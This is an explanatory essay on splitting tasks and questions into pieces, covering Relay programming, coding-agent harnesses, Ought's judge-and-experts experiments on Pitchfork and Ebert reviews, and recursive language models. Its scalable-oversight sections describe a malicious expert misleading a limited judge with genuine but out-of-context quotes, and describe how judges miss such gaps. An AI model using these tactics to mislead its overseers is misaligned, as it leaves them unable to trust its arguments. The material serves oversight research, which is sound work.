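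Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2024), in *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask*, followed 17 engineers in two further projects. Writing the code for one prepared piece took 31 to 83 minutes on average, depending on the project and the kind of piece, and engineers finished about 80% of the pieces within two hours. So even when a specialist has divided the work in advance, a natural piece of professional programming takes several times as long as a Relay turn. Full-time staff who knew the system still wrote 44% of the code in one project and 29% in the other.

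Some engineers liked not having to know the rest, and one said it didn't matter because they only had to focus on their own part. Another complained that the tasks were too small and that there were "many split losses". A third said they could have written more realistic tests if they had known what the app was for. This last complaint matters because testing was Relay's most promising defence against bugs, and good tests depend on anticipating what could go wrong, which often requires knowing the larger purpose.

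The overhead can also consist of many tiny steps. George Mason University's *Microtask Programming* reports that a small crowd built a to-do list service with 13 functions and only four defects. The work took 350 microtasks, or about 27 per function.

### Coding agents that start without memory

Goldhaber later remarked that people play a kind of Relay with themselves whenever they leave a project for a week and come back to it. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision, are in this position all the time. A long project doesn't fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so the work continues in a new session that starts with no memory of the last one.

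Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handles the missing memory through the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it receives. The first session sets up the project, and every later session makes some progress and leaves a structured update. Anthropic explains that a new session can quickly catch up by reading a progress file and the history of changes to the code.

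According to notes on a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference, the first session takes a vague request, such as building a browser, and writes a list of features, a progress file and a start-up script. It also sets up a code repository. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. Relay's players had found similar tactics in 2018. They used task lists and tests, and they made a habit of preparing the next person's turn. The harness requires these tactics from the start, while each new Relay player had to discover them or happen to follow someone who used them.

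Anthropic later divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and reports that this arrangement built complete applications over several hours. InfoQ (2026) gives five to fifteen rounds per run, with some runs lasting up to four hours. In a four-hour run, a round would take between 16 and 48 minutes, roughly two to five times as long as a ten-minute turn in Relay. Reading time differs more. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, where a Relay player would use up the whole turn, so r is close to zero and nearly the whole session is left for work.

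Successive agent sessions running the same model also have the advantage of sharing a style and skill level. Shlegeris expected a relay to slow down if the previous programmer had a very different style, and Ought struggled with players of unequal skill. But the sessions may share blind spots, so one could well miss a bug that the previous one missed. That is a reason to keep evaluation separate from generation, as Anthropic's later harness does.

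Even so, agents have limits of their own. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that start it afresh. Anthropic gives this as an example of a harness that assumes a weakness in the model, and warns that such assumptions can go out of date as models improve. A relay's performance can therefore change with the worker even if the handover method stays the same.

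These are a developer's accounts of its own engineering, and they don't compare a relay of sessions with one uninterrupted worker, so we can't use them to estimate the overhead, for which Relay has no figure. They are strong evidence that a worker without memory can, in principle, take over unfinished code. They are much weaker evidence about self-contained subtasks, because an agent usually has access to the entire codebase and knows what product it is building. If a note is unclear, the agent can open the relevant file, whereas a Mosaic participant who received an unclear question had nowhere else to look.

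## Finding a way to split the question: a judge and two experts

In both of its exploratory experiments, Ought asked people to produce an answer in pieces. In March 2019 it changed the task so that two experts supplied finished answers and participants had to work out, in pieces, which one to trust. Ought gave four reasons for the change.

One difficulty was the size of the trees that generation needed. Oracles could answer whole branches and leave the hardest ones to the participants, but someone would have to pick which branches to leave. A natural choice is an adversary who wins by finding a case where decomposition fails, and that game is already close to factored evaluation.

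Ought also saw no point in rebuilding abilities that already exist. If an expert or a trained model can answer a question well, a group gains little by working out the answer in small steps, as long as the group can tell whether the answer is good. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

The remaining reason is that factored generation gives a model demonstrations to copy, but if the model can't copy them exactly, training also requires a way to rank its mistakes. Suppose a person lists the nouns in a sentence as "dog, park, ball", and the model can produce only "dog, park" or "dog, park, ball, quickly". The demonstration alone doesn't show which attempt is better, so developers would need a separate measure of how far each attempt is from the demonstration. A judge who compares the two attempts ranks them directly.

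### The Pitchfork game

The new game used album reviews from Pitchfork, an online music magazine. The root question is what the reviewer thinks of the album. Two experts have read the whole review, and each offers an answer. One is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge can read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, so she never sees the whole review. She can ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert can lie about what a quote from the review says or where it appears in the text.

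Suppose the review praises an album's production at length and ends by calling the songs forgettable. The honest expert answers that the reviewer likes the sound but not the songs, while the malicious expert answers that the reviewer loves the album and has a few small complaints. Clara, the judge, asks, "What is the harshest thing the reviewer says about the songs?" Both experts respond with genuine quotes from the review. The honest expert quotes the line about forgettable songs, and the malicious expert quotes a remark that one track runs too long.

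Clara's question starts a new round of the game, in which another judge, Dan, has to pick the honest reply from these two. Dan has his own 650 characters and six questions, and each question he asked would bring in another judge. But he can see that "forgettable" is harsher than "too long", so he chooses without asking anything, and that branch ends. A cleverer malicious expert might have claimed that "forgettable" referred to the band's previous album. The quote would still be real, and Dan would have to ask about the sentences around it.

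The game succeeds only if judges consistently pick the honest answer, even against a very strong malicious expert. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, pointed out that this is hard to test because the claim covers every possible malicious strategy, and human players may not find the best ones. Ought therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages that the honest one lacked. This makes an honest win better evidence for the method but a malicious win harder to interpret, because the advantages may have decided it.

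By October 2019 Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these questions. Some malicious experts won only because a participant misread a question or a passage, so Ought began looking into ensembling, in which several people do the same task and vote. More disappointingly, nobody had found a good general way to choose the questions.

### Four strategies, none sufficient

Ought had expected that if it set the rules and gave players feedback, more and more people would try to win and would learn what to ask. Some useful norms and tactics did appear, but many of the strategies fitted only the rules of this game or the form of a Pitchfork review. For example, a player might learn to ask for the last paragraph first because reviewers tend to put their verdict there. That wouldn't help anyone judge advice on climate policy, the kind of question Ought ultimately cared about.

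Ought recorded four strategies from this period. In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into claims, and the experts give evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better. The malicious answer in the example contains two claims, that the reviewer loves the album and that the complaints are small. Once the judge separates them, an expert has to defend the second claim without relying on the praise for the production.

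Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences asks the experts for the probability that each answer is the better one, the parts of each answer that are likely to mislead, and the evidence that should most change the judge's mind. The malicious expert can give false probabilities, so the judge still depends on evidence she can check.

Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts, "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two ..." The judge then carries out the procedure. This is the most general of the four approaches, since it doesn't rely on anything specific to reviews or music. But the malicious expert will recommend a procedure too, and choosing between two procedures may be no easier than choosing between two answers.

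In Factored Justification, by Saunders, and the similar Factored Explanation, by Mati Roy, the experts start by writing a complete argument for each answer, arranged in levels and in a standard format. The judges then check the two arguments. The experts do all the splitting, which suits the intended use because they represent models that know more than the people overseeing them. Ought's next experiment, on film reviews, used much the same kind of argument.

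Ought thought that none of the four was sufficient on its own, though all of them contained something worth developing.

### Two months without an answer

The trees still grew large after Ought switched to evaluation. In what Ought called an extreme example, one ran for over two months without reaching a decision at the root. It contained 42 subquestions and took 195 assignments by 22 participants.

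That is about 4.6 assignments per subquestion. Each subquestion needs at least three pieces of work, an answer from each expert and a decision from a judge, and more if the judge asks a question and someone has to return to the workspace later. The tree took two months, but it received only about three assignments a day, so much of that time must have been spent waiting rather than working.

Ought's tree was no larger than the rules allow after just two rounds of questions. If every judge above the bottom level uses all six questions, the root judge produces 6 subquestions and the judges below produce 36 more, so a full three-level tree has 42. Ought's tree may have had a different shape. A fourth level would bring the total to 258 subquestions, or about 1,200 assignments at the same rate.

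Ought responded with a variant called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each yields to the other's answer everywhere else. By the formula for the size of a tree, the saving grows quickly with depth:

| Levels | Judges if everyone asks six questions | Judges on a single path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 43 | 3 |
| 4 | 259 | 4 |
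| 5 | 1,555 | 5 |

Debate relies on the same shortcut, which reduces an impractical amount of work to a manageable one, but it works only if the path leads to the flaw. In the example, the honest expert would choose the branch about the songs, and one more question might expose the lie. If a false answer rests on many small distortions, no single branch will look very bad. An expert may also be unable to say where a long argument goes wrong, as happened in later debate experiments.

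### Too little time or too hard a task

More than 60 people took part in the experiments, working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. That is around two and a half hours each, much of it presumably spent playing their roles. Inventing a general method for catching liars is a research problem, and few people would expect participants to solve it in the time left over. This suggests that the missing strategies reflect a limit of the participants.

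Ought's own staff also found it difficult to split the question, so the players' inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Ought concluded that a few people had to work on strategies in concentrated stretches, and that a background in probability and logic helped. The difficulty would then still come from the participants, but Ought had yet to test whether working this way would solve it. Shah similarly concluded that training the people who oversee AI systems is particularly important, but judged the experiments too exploratory for any big conclusions.

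If there were a barrier in principle, one would expect the same kind of question to defeat every strategy, however long people worked on it. Ought reported no such pattern. It reported a lack of ideas, and trees that took too long to show whether an idea worked. These results don't rule out a barrier in principle, but they give little evidence for one. It would be more informative to see whether people with more time, or models with more practice, can find good splits.

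### Ought's staff take over the design

Ought gave its employees the job of designing strategies that should work beyond reading comprehension. Participants would only carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. Ought planned to add more layers once it had robust guarantees for each stage.

The GPT-2 pilots of the same year tested whether a model could learn to split questions from human examples. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, the model had to produce subquestions about the frog's volume and a cell's volume, then an instruction to divide the first by the second. Ought found that GPT-2 could learn this only from highly structured data. The 15% match with people's steps may understate its ability, because an equally good split, such as dividing the frog's weight by a cell's weight, would not count as a match. Ought called the results weak initial evidence,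 and they are now mainly of historical interest.

By 2023 Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers, and its staff were designing decompositions for models to carry out. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. They started with a simple decomposition, ran it on papers with known answers, looked through a record of every step to find where it had gone wrong, fixed that step, and ran it again.

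The initial system used a small model to pick the paragraph most relevant to the question, then had OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answer from that paragraph. The system had three tasks. The first was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The second was to name the experiments in a paper and the groups of participants in each (the trial's "arms"), and to report how well each group had kept to the treatment. The third was to answer questions from QASPER, a set of questions about natural language processing papers.

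| What the system had to do | First version | Final version | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there was a placebo | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Name the experiments | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Name the trial arms | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Report adherence to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer QASPER questions | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The first version misclassified 14 trials. All of them had used a placebo, and each time the first step had missed the paragraph where this was clearest. The staff added two lines of reasoning. One copied how they read a paper, by listing the trial arms and checking whether any looked like a placebo group. The other checked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo and then combined the answers. The record showed that almost all the improvement came from checking the paragraphs. Copying the staff's own reasoning contributed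 very little, which is a reason to be cautious about designing decompositions by introspection.

For the other two tasks, the staff found a better way to choose paragraphs. They gave the model a paragraph and the question, and measured how readily it would continue with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that sentence has *t* tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the score is

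score = exp[(1/t) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_t)],

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to a token after the ones before it. The score is a kind of average probability. A low score means that the model finds "not mentioned" an unlikely reply, so the paragraph probably contains the answer. On the adherence questions, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%.

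Only part of the improvement came from splitting. On QASPER, better selection raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and the rest of the gain came from showing the model worked examples of good answers. Simple rules could also compete on the easiest task. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly. Splitting still clearly helped the model of the time, since putting the paper into the prompt gave 69% and 30% on these two tasks, far below the final decomposition.

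The QASPER result also bears on Ought's 2019 complaint that strategies didn't generalise. The staff had developed this decomposition on clinical trials, and it carried over to papers from another field. But both tasks consist of finding the right passages and answering from them, and the staff always had correct answers to check against. Reppert and colleagues expected models to eventually take over designing decompositions, but people still did nearly all of that work in their own studies.

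### Models that choose their own splits

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the task. A recursive language model (RLM) keeps its input as a variable in a Python session instead of loading it all into its context window. The software gives the model the text's length, its opening and instructions for reaching the rest. The model writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it into pieces and calls another model on each piece. The replies are stored in more variables, and the first model receives only a short extract of what its code prints. Ought's pointers had also let a person handle data without reading it.

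Nobody specifies the pieces in advance. Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth of the recursion. At depth 0 the model can run code on the text but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can split their own tasks again. With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, the scores were as follows:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
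|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large codebase | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Questions answered from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 |
| OOLONG: classify nearly every line, then combine | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: compare nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 76 |

The comparison with GPT-5 alone is misleading for codebases and document collections, because many of those inputs didn't fit into its context window. Comparing depth 0 with the greater depths is a fairer test of decomposition. Calling other models adds little beyond what running code achieves when the task is to find something in a large collection. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94 on the document questions once it could keep the text in a file. Calls help much more when nearly every line needs a judgement that code can't make. On OOLONG, an RLM cost about three times as much per question as GPT-5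 alone, but this isn't directly comparable to the overhead in Mosaic, because the RLM's calls went to a cheaper model.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated the OOLONG test with GPT-5 and found a much smaller effect. Allowing calls raised the score from 50.5 to 53, whereas in the original test it rose from 36 to 56. On the other two tasks they repeated, GPT-5 did better without calls. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from handling the text through code. Calls were less useful for questions about long dialogues and documents, where the evidence is scattered throughout the text. A memoir or an album review is more like these than like a codebase.

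Their own method ran eight attempts in parallel and chose one based on agreement between the attempts, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised the OOLONG score to 60.7 without calls and 65.5 with them. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation that eight attempts use, but the result still suggests that a model's first approach to a long text is often not its best.

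Zhang and colleagues found the same on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with hints on how to decompose the problems. But in mathematics it did worse as an RLM when it had to find its own split, scoring 5.6%, compared with 26% alone and 32% with hints. The same happened in computer science, where it scored 11%, compared with 40.4% alone and 46% with hints. So the model could carry out a good decomposition of these problems but couldn't reliably invent one. Similarly, players in Relay could write a primality test once somebody noticed they needed one.

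Adding levels can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 66 to 44 on the codebase questions as the depth rose from 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results at greater depths to frequent coding errors, which spread once the models further down also write code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication with 20 questions per condition, found that Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG when working alone, 60 at depth 1 and 55 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 when working alone to 42.1 at depth 1, but most of that gain may have nothing to do with splitting. Wang notes that DeepSeek had found the answers when working alone and lost the points because it wrote them in the wrong format.

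### Training a model to split

All these models had to split tasks without much training for it, rather like Ought's players in their first week. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model to fill every position in the tree. Each copy receives the reward

R = s + λ × (average *s* of the copies it called),

where *s*, between 0 and 1, measures success at the assigned task and λ sets how much good delegation counts. Using the average keeps a copy from collecting rewards just by handing out more subtasks. It could still raise the average by asking for trivial things, but then it would have to solve the hard part itself to earn the first term.

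The trained model handled harder tasks than it had practised on, with up to ten levels of delegation. In one test environment, it had to make an object from ingredients that it first had to make from other ingredients, so the recipes practically determined how to split the task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) adds evaluation, the skill that Ought's judges needed, by training one model to split a task, solve the pieces and judge the results. Its main finding is that learning to judge subtasks also changes how the model solves them.

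Isolating subproblems may help a model learn. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reads all earlier steps with one that starts a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Given enough data, both did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. A model that reads all earlier steps can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier number that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. The paper's argument assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on its description, which is Ought's requirement that a subtask be self-contained. The result is therefore not evidence that hard questions can always be split this way.

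The best evidence that splitting is a learnable skill comes from Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. In their main experiments with RLMs, they trained only the root model, which decides how to split, and gave no training signal for the calls that solve the pieces. The decompositions it learned on short texts also worked on texts 2 to 64 times as long. Some carried over to another subject. For instance, a model that had practised finding pieces of writing in a similar style improved at finding similar mathematics problems. In another experiment, training on synthetic tasks improved a 27-billion-parameter model's performance by an average of 26.9% across a set of hard long-text tasks and cut the number of tokens it used by about half.

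These results support the view that Ought's players lacked practice, because a training run gives a model far more attempts than anyone can fit into two and a half hours a week. But the researchers chose pairs of tasks they knew shared a structure, such as ranking a collection or labelling every item, whereas Ought wanted strategies for questions whose structure nobody knows beforehand. The models that answered the calls could make mistakes, but none was trying to mislead the root model, while one of the two experts in the Pitchfork game was always trying to mislead the judge.

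## Arguments about film reviews judged one step at a time

In Ought's next experiment, experts wrote out the whole argument beforehand, much as in Factored Justification. The judges only had to say how convincing each step was and no longer invented their own questions. William Saunders and his colleagues at Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The researchers knew which claims were true, so they could count how often the judges were wrong.

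### From a review to a verdict

Each trial went through five stages.

1. An expert read a randomly chosen review in full, from the website of the film critic Roger Ebert, and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
2. The same expert built a tree of evidence for the claim, with subclaims below it and quotes from the review below each subclaim. The expert argued for the claim even when it was false.
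3. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals. A rebuttal could show, for example, that the first expert had taken a line out of context. But it had to be a quote too, so the second expert couldn't explain what was wrong.
4. Judges who hadn't read the review each received one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true.
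5. The experimenters combined the estimates for each step and accepted the root claim only if every step passed.

This last stage applies the weakest-link rule, which rejects an argument if any of its steps is judged weak. If a root claim is false, its argument should have a weak step. Either one of the subclaims is false, so the review as a whole can't support it, or the subclaims are true but don't establish the root claim. One alert group of judges can therefore stop a bad argument. The drawback is that a good argument is also rejected if judges wrongly find a single step weak.

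Ought tested every claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim and had to guess. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims linked the quotes to the root claim. No participant saw the same tree at both depth 1 and depth 2.

### A false claim about a Chinese film

Ought published a simplified version of one tree, which almost certainly concerns Ebert's review of *To Live* (1994), Zhang Yimou's film about a Chinese family from the 1940s to the 1960s. The root claim is false. The last column shows lines from the review that an expert could have used as support, though Ought's expert may have picked others.

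| Part of the tree | What it claims | A line in the review that seems to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Root claim | The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the world even though China banned the film | None directly, as it rests on the subclaims |
| Subclaim 1 | The reviewer stresses the film's political view of Chinese history | "history being written, celebrated, and mourned" |
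| Subclaim 2 | The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism | "ordinary human lives conducted under terrifying conditions" |
| Subclaim 3 | The reviewer describes a politically charged reception | "this film offended Beijing" |
| Subclaim 4 | The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban | "it is playing all over the world" |

This tree has five steps, one for each of the four subclaims and one from the subclaims to the root claim. A judge who gets that last step has to assume that all four subclaims are true. None of them connects the reviewer's excitement to the politics, but together they sound like a complete case because they mention politics, a ban and an excited reviewer. According to Ought, the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history would reach people, and the judges overlooked the missing connection.

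Ought thought the second expert had no way to point this out, because Ebert never states the flaw in his review. But he comes close when he calls Zhang a filmmaker "who stands apart from all the political currents", a line that easily fits into the 200 characters allowed for rebuttals. Quoting it might have made Eva look again, even though it doesn't name the gap. Unless the judges saw this line and ignored it, a better choice of rebuttal could have helped even under the existing rules.

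### Turning disagreement into a verdict

Ought built trees for 51 reviews. In 49 of these trees, at least four people judged each step, and the analysis uses the 2,722 judgments from those 49.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. On most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert meant the claim to be false. The experts evidently overestimated how easily judges would see through their false claims. Judges agreed almost unanimously on some of the true claims, but on none of the false ones.

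Because the judges disagreed so much, the verdict depends on how their estimates are combined. Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determines which estimate represents the group, from the most doubtful judge's (near the 1st percentile) to the middle one (the 50th). The step passes if that estimate exceeds the threshold.

Suppose four judges give a step 20%, 70%, 75% and 80%. The table shows how three settings that Ought reported would treat this invented step, and each setting's actual results for the 49 trees at depth 2.

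| Percentile | Threshold | The invented step | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | Fails, with 21.5% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | Passes, with 57.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | Fails, with 72.5% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Ought cared most about precision. That makes sense if the verdicts are meant to train a model, because accepting a false claim rewards the model for a misleading argument.

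All three settings look reasonable, and the task doesn't determine which one is right, but the number of correct verdicts ranges from 27 to 33 out of 49. Ought called the method brittle for this reason, and found that only a small fraction of possible settings combined high precision with high accuracy.

### Results at three depths

Ought chose the settings for its main comparison after seeing the data. At each depth, it picked the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%.

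| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Chosen percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Chosen threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

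The verdicts at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although the analysis was supposed to cover 49. Only the depth-2 verdicts add up to 49.

At depth 0, the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is somewhat worse than a coin toss but easily explained by chance. So judges couldn't tell from the wording of a claim whether it was true, and anything they got right at the other depths had to come from the evidence.

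With the settings for depth 2, a single strong doubt was enough for rejection. A step had seven or eight judgments on average, so the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate. A tree has about four steps and 32 judgments, and practically every judgment had to be above 23%. This suits judges who lean towards belief, since a very low estimate is rare and probably means that someone noticed a problem. But it also makes the result depend on the number of judges, which Ought didn't keep constant. A step with twelve judges is more likely to include a doubter than a step with four.

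### What 49 trees can show

An accuracy of 69% is modest here, because 25 of the 49 claims were false and someone who called every claim false without reading anything would score 51%. At depth 2, the method judged 34 claims correctly, nine more than this baseline. Its high precision also came from accepting few claims, and it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

With so few trees, chance can strongly affect the results. For 34 correct verdicts out of 49, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 55% to 80%. Precision is even less certain because it rests on only eleven accepted claims. Ten of them were true, which gives an interval from about 62% to 98%. At the low end, more than a third of accepted claims would be false.

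These intervals assume that the settings were fixed in advance. Choosing them afterwards makes a method look better than it is, because the best settings for one set of trees partly fit chance features of that set. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a medical questionnaire. Choosing the best cutoff score separately for each simulated sample of 100 people overestimated the test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With samples of 1,000, the average was 1.8 points. Ought had half as many cases as the smaller samples and tuned two settings instead of one. An error of 6.4 points would correspond to one or two of its 24 true claims, and the real error could be larger.

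The depth-0 results also suggest how much tuning can raise the scores. Judges there had no evidence and did not know which claims were true, yet after tuning, the method reached 100% precision and 55% accuracy by accepting two claims that both happened to be true. So 55% may be a fairer baseline than 51%, and it equals the accuracy of the worst of the three depth-2 settings above.

Still, luck and tuning probably don't explain everything. If someone drew eleven of the 49 claims at random, the chance of getting at least ten true ones would be less than 1 in 500. Trying many settings raises that chance, but even if the search amounted to twenty independent attempts, the chance would be about 1 in 30. The judgments of individual steps also suggest that the result wasn't just luck and tuning. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, then found the lowest value in each tree.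 That value was below 25% in nine trees with false root claims and one with a true root claim. Judges who saw a single step could therefore spot some bad arguments, though most of the false claims had no step rated that low.

The data can't show whether subclaims helped. If we leave out the two extra trees at depth 1, the method got 31 to 33 verdicts right at that depth and 34 at depth 2, a difference of one to three trees. Ought had also tuned the settings separately for each depth. It acknowledged that its results don't show a significant difference between the depths, and called this comparison one of the most interesting things to follow up. The improvement over guessing shows that quotes help a judge, but a depth-1 tree has just one step, so evidence for decomposition would have to come from an improvement between depth 1 and depth 2.

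### Why the verdicts were wrong

Ought read through the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% to find out what had gone wrong. It counted nine false positives (false claims the method accepted) and twelve false negatives (true claims it rejected). The precision and accuracy reported for this setting imply eight false positives, so one of the figures must be slightly off. A tree could fail for several reasons. Ought didn't sort these reasons by where the fault lay, but most are fairly easy to place.

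| Cause | Trees | Where the fault mainly lay | Remedy proposed, but not tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 of 9 false positives | Participant limit and design choice | Rebuttals in the expert's own words, better training |
| A step was too complex | 8 of 9 false positives | Design choice, possibly a barrier of principle | Simpler steps in larger trees, practice |
| Quotes were ambiguous or figurative | 3 of 9 false positives | Possible barrier of principle | Rebuttals in the expert's own words, training |
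| The root claim wasn't clearly false | 3 of 9 false positives | Participant limit | Several people check the claim first |
| The second expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 of 9 false positives | Participant limit | Quality control |
| Evidence was indirect or ambiguous | 6 of 12 false negatives | Possible barrier of principle | Deeper trees |
| The root claim wasn't clearly true | 5 of 12 false negatives | Participant limit | Several people check the claim first |
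| The tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 of 12 false negatives | Participant limit | Several people check the tree |
| The claim was vague or badly defined | 3 of 12 false negatives | Participant limit | Several people check the tree |
| A subclaim was too specific | 3 of 12 false negatives | Participant limit | Several people check the tree |

Eight of the 21 wrong verdicts may reflect the experts' mistakes rather than the judges', because it was doubtful whether the experts had correctly labeled the root claim as true or false. Without those eight trees, the method would have got 28 of 41 right, or 68%, instead of 28 of 49, or 57%. The 68% figure is too generous, because Ought looked for doubtful claims only among the errors, and some of the correct verdicts may rest on doubtful claims as well. Some mislabeling was to be expected, since even perfectly calibrated experts who are 90%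 sure of each claim will be wrong, on average, about five claims in 49.

Experts also made mistakes when they built the arguments, and Ought found that these contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives. Under the weakest-link rule, one careless subclaim is enough to get a true root claim rejected. If the expert writes that the reviewer "loved every scene" when the review only praises the film, judges will rightly reject that step, even though a more modest subclaim would have supported the root claim just as well. Having a second person check the tree would probably have helped.

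The false positives are more worrying for decomposition. In five of the nine, Ought found no fault with the root claim, the clarity of the quotes or the choice of rebuttals. The judges failed to notice that evidence was missing, in four of those cases partly because the step was complex. Missing evidence is hard to notice because a page of relevant-looking material gives no sign of the gap.

But in the tree about the Chinese film, Eva could have noticed without reading the review that no subclaim linked the reviewer's excitement to politics. Missing this gap looks more like a participant limit than a result of her isolation. A rule made the problem worse by keeping the second expert from describing the flaw in a plain sentence. Ought suggested letting rebuttals be claims, each with its own quotes and its own rebuttal. That would let the expert explain the flaw to the judges, but it would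 also give an expert who wants to mislead them another way to do it.

The complexity of the steps is harder to classify. Ought meant each step to be easy to check, but many judges had to weigh subtle differences in wording or work out how a rebuttal affected the evidence above it. This was partly because Ought kept the trees small. With more levels, experts could have spelled out the missing links, and Eva's step might have become two simpler ones. But some differences in meaning may stay just as hard to judge however finely the argument is divided.

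The three trees with ambiguous or figurative quotes raise a similar doubt, because a quote can mislead a reader who can't see the rest of the text. In one tree, the phrase "rich kids" from Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013) seemed to mean high-school students, but it referred to adult activists.

Among the false negatives, those caused by indirect evidence are the most likely to reflect a limit in principle on factored evaluation. Ought cites a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with one small indignity after another, from a jerk in a pickup truck to a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. No sentence calls the film good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive. An expert who has to support "the reviewer likes this film" with a few short quotes has very little to choose from. Ought attributed such cases to "fundamental limitations of factored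 evaluation with small trees" and expected larger trees to help.

However, five of the six trees with indirect evidence also had a doubtful root claim or a mistake by the expert. Indirect evidence was the only recorded cause of just one false negative, and one case is too few to show whether it defeats the method.

### Flaws in the experiment

Ought acknowledged weaknesses in its design, several of which probably made the method look better. The same expert wrote each claim and its supporting tree, with instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. These experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. The claims also stayed close to the text, because a small tree can't support much inference. A claim that requires several steps of interpretation, such as one about a critic's view of cinema in general, might have been far harder to judge.

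Nobody checked whether the experts were equally good at arguing for true and false claims. Most people have less practice arguing for claims they know are false. If the trees for false claims were clumsier, judges could have rejected them for being badly argued, and a skilled deceiver would have got more of them accepted. In the earlier Pitchfork game, the malicious expert had extra advantages meant to avoid this problem.

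The amount of text judges saw also differed between depths. Judges at depth 1 saw 200 characters of quotes and 200 of rebuttals. At depth 2, judges of the top step saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, though some of the extra characters were standard wording that added no information. The extra text gave depth 2 a small advantage, but it still didn't clearly beat depth 1.

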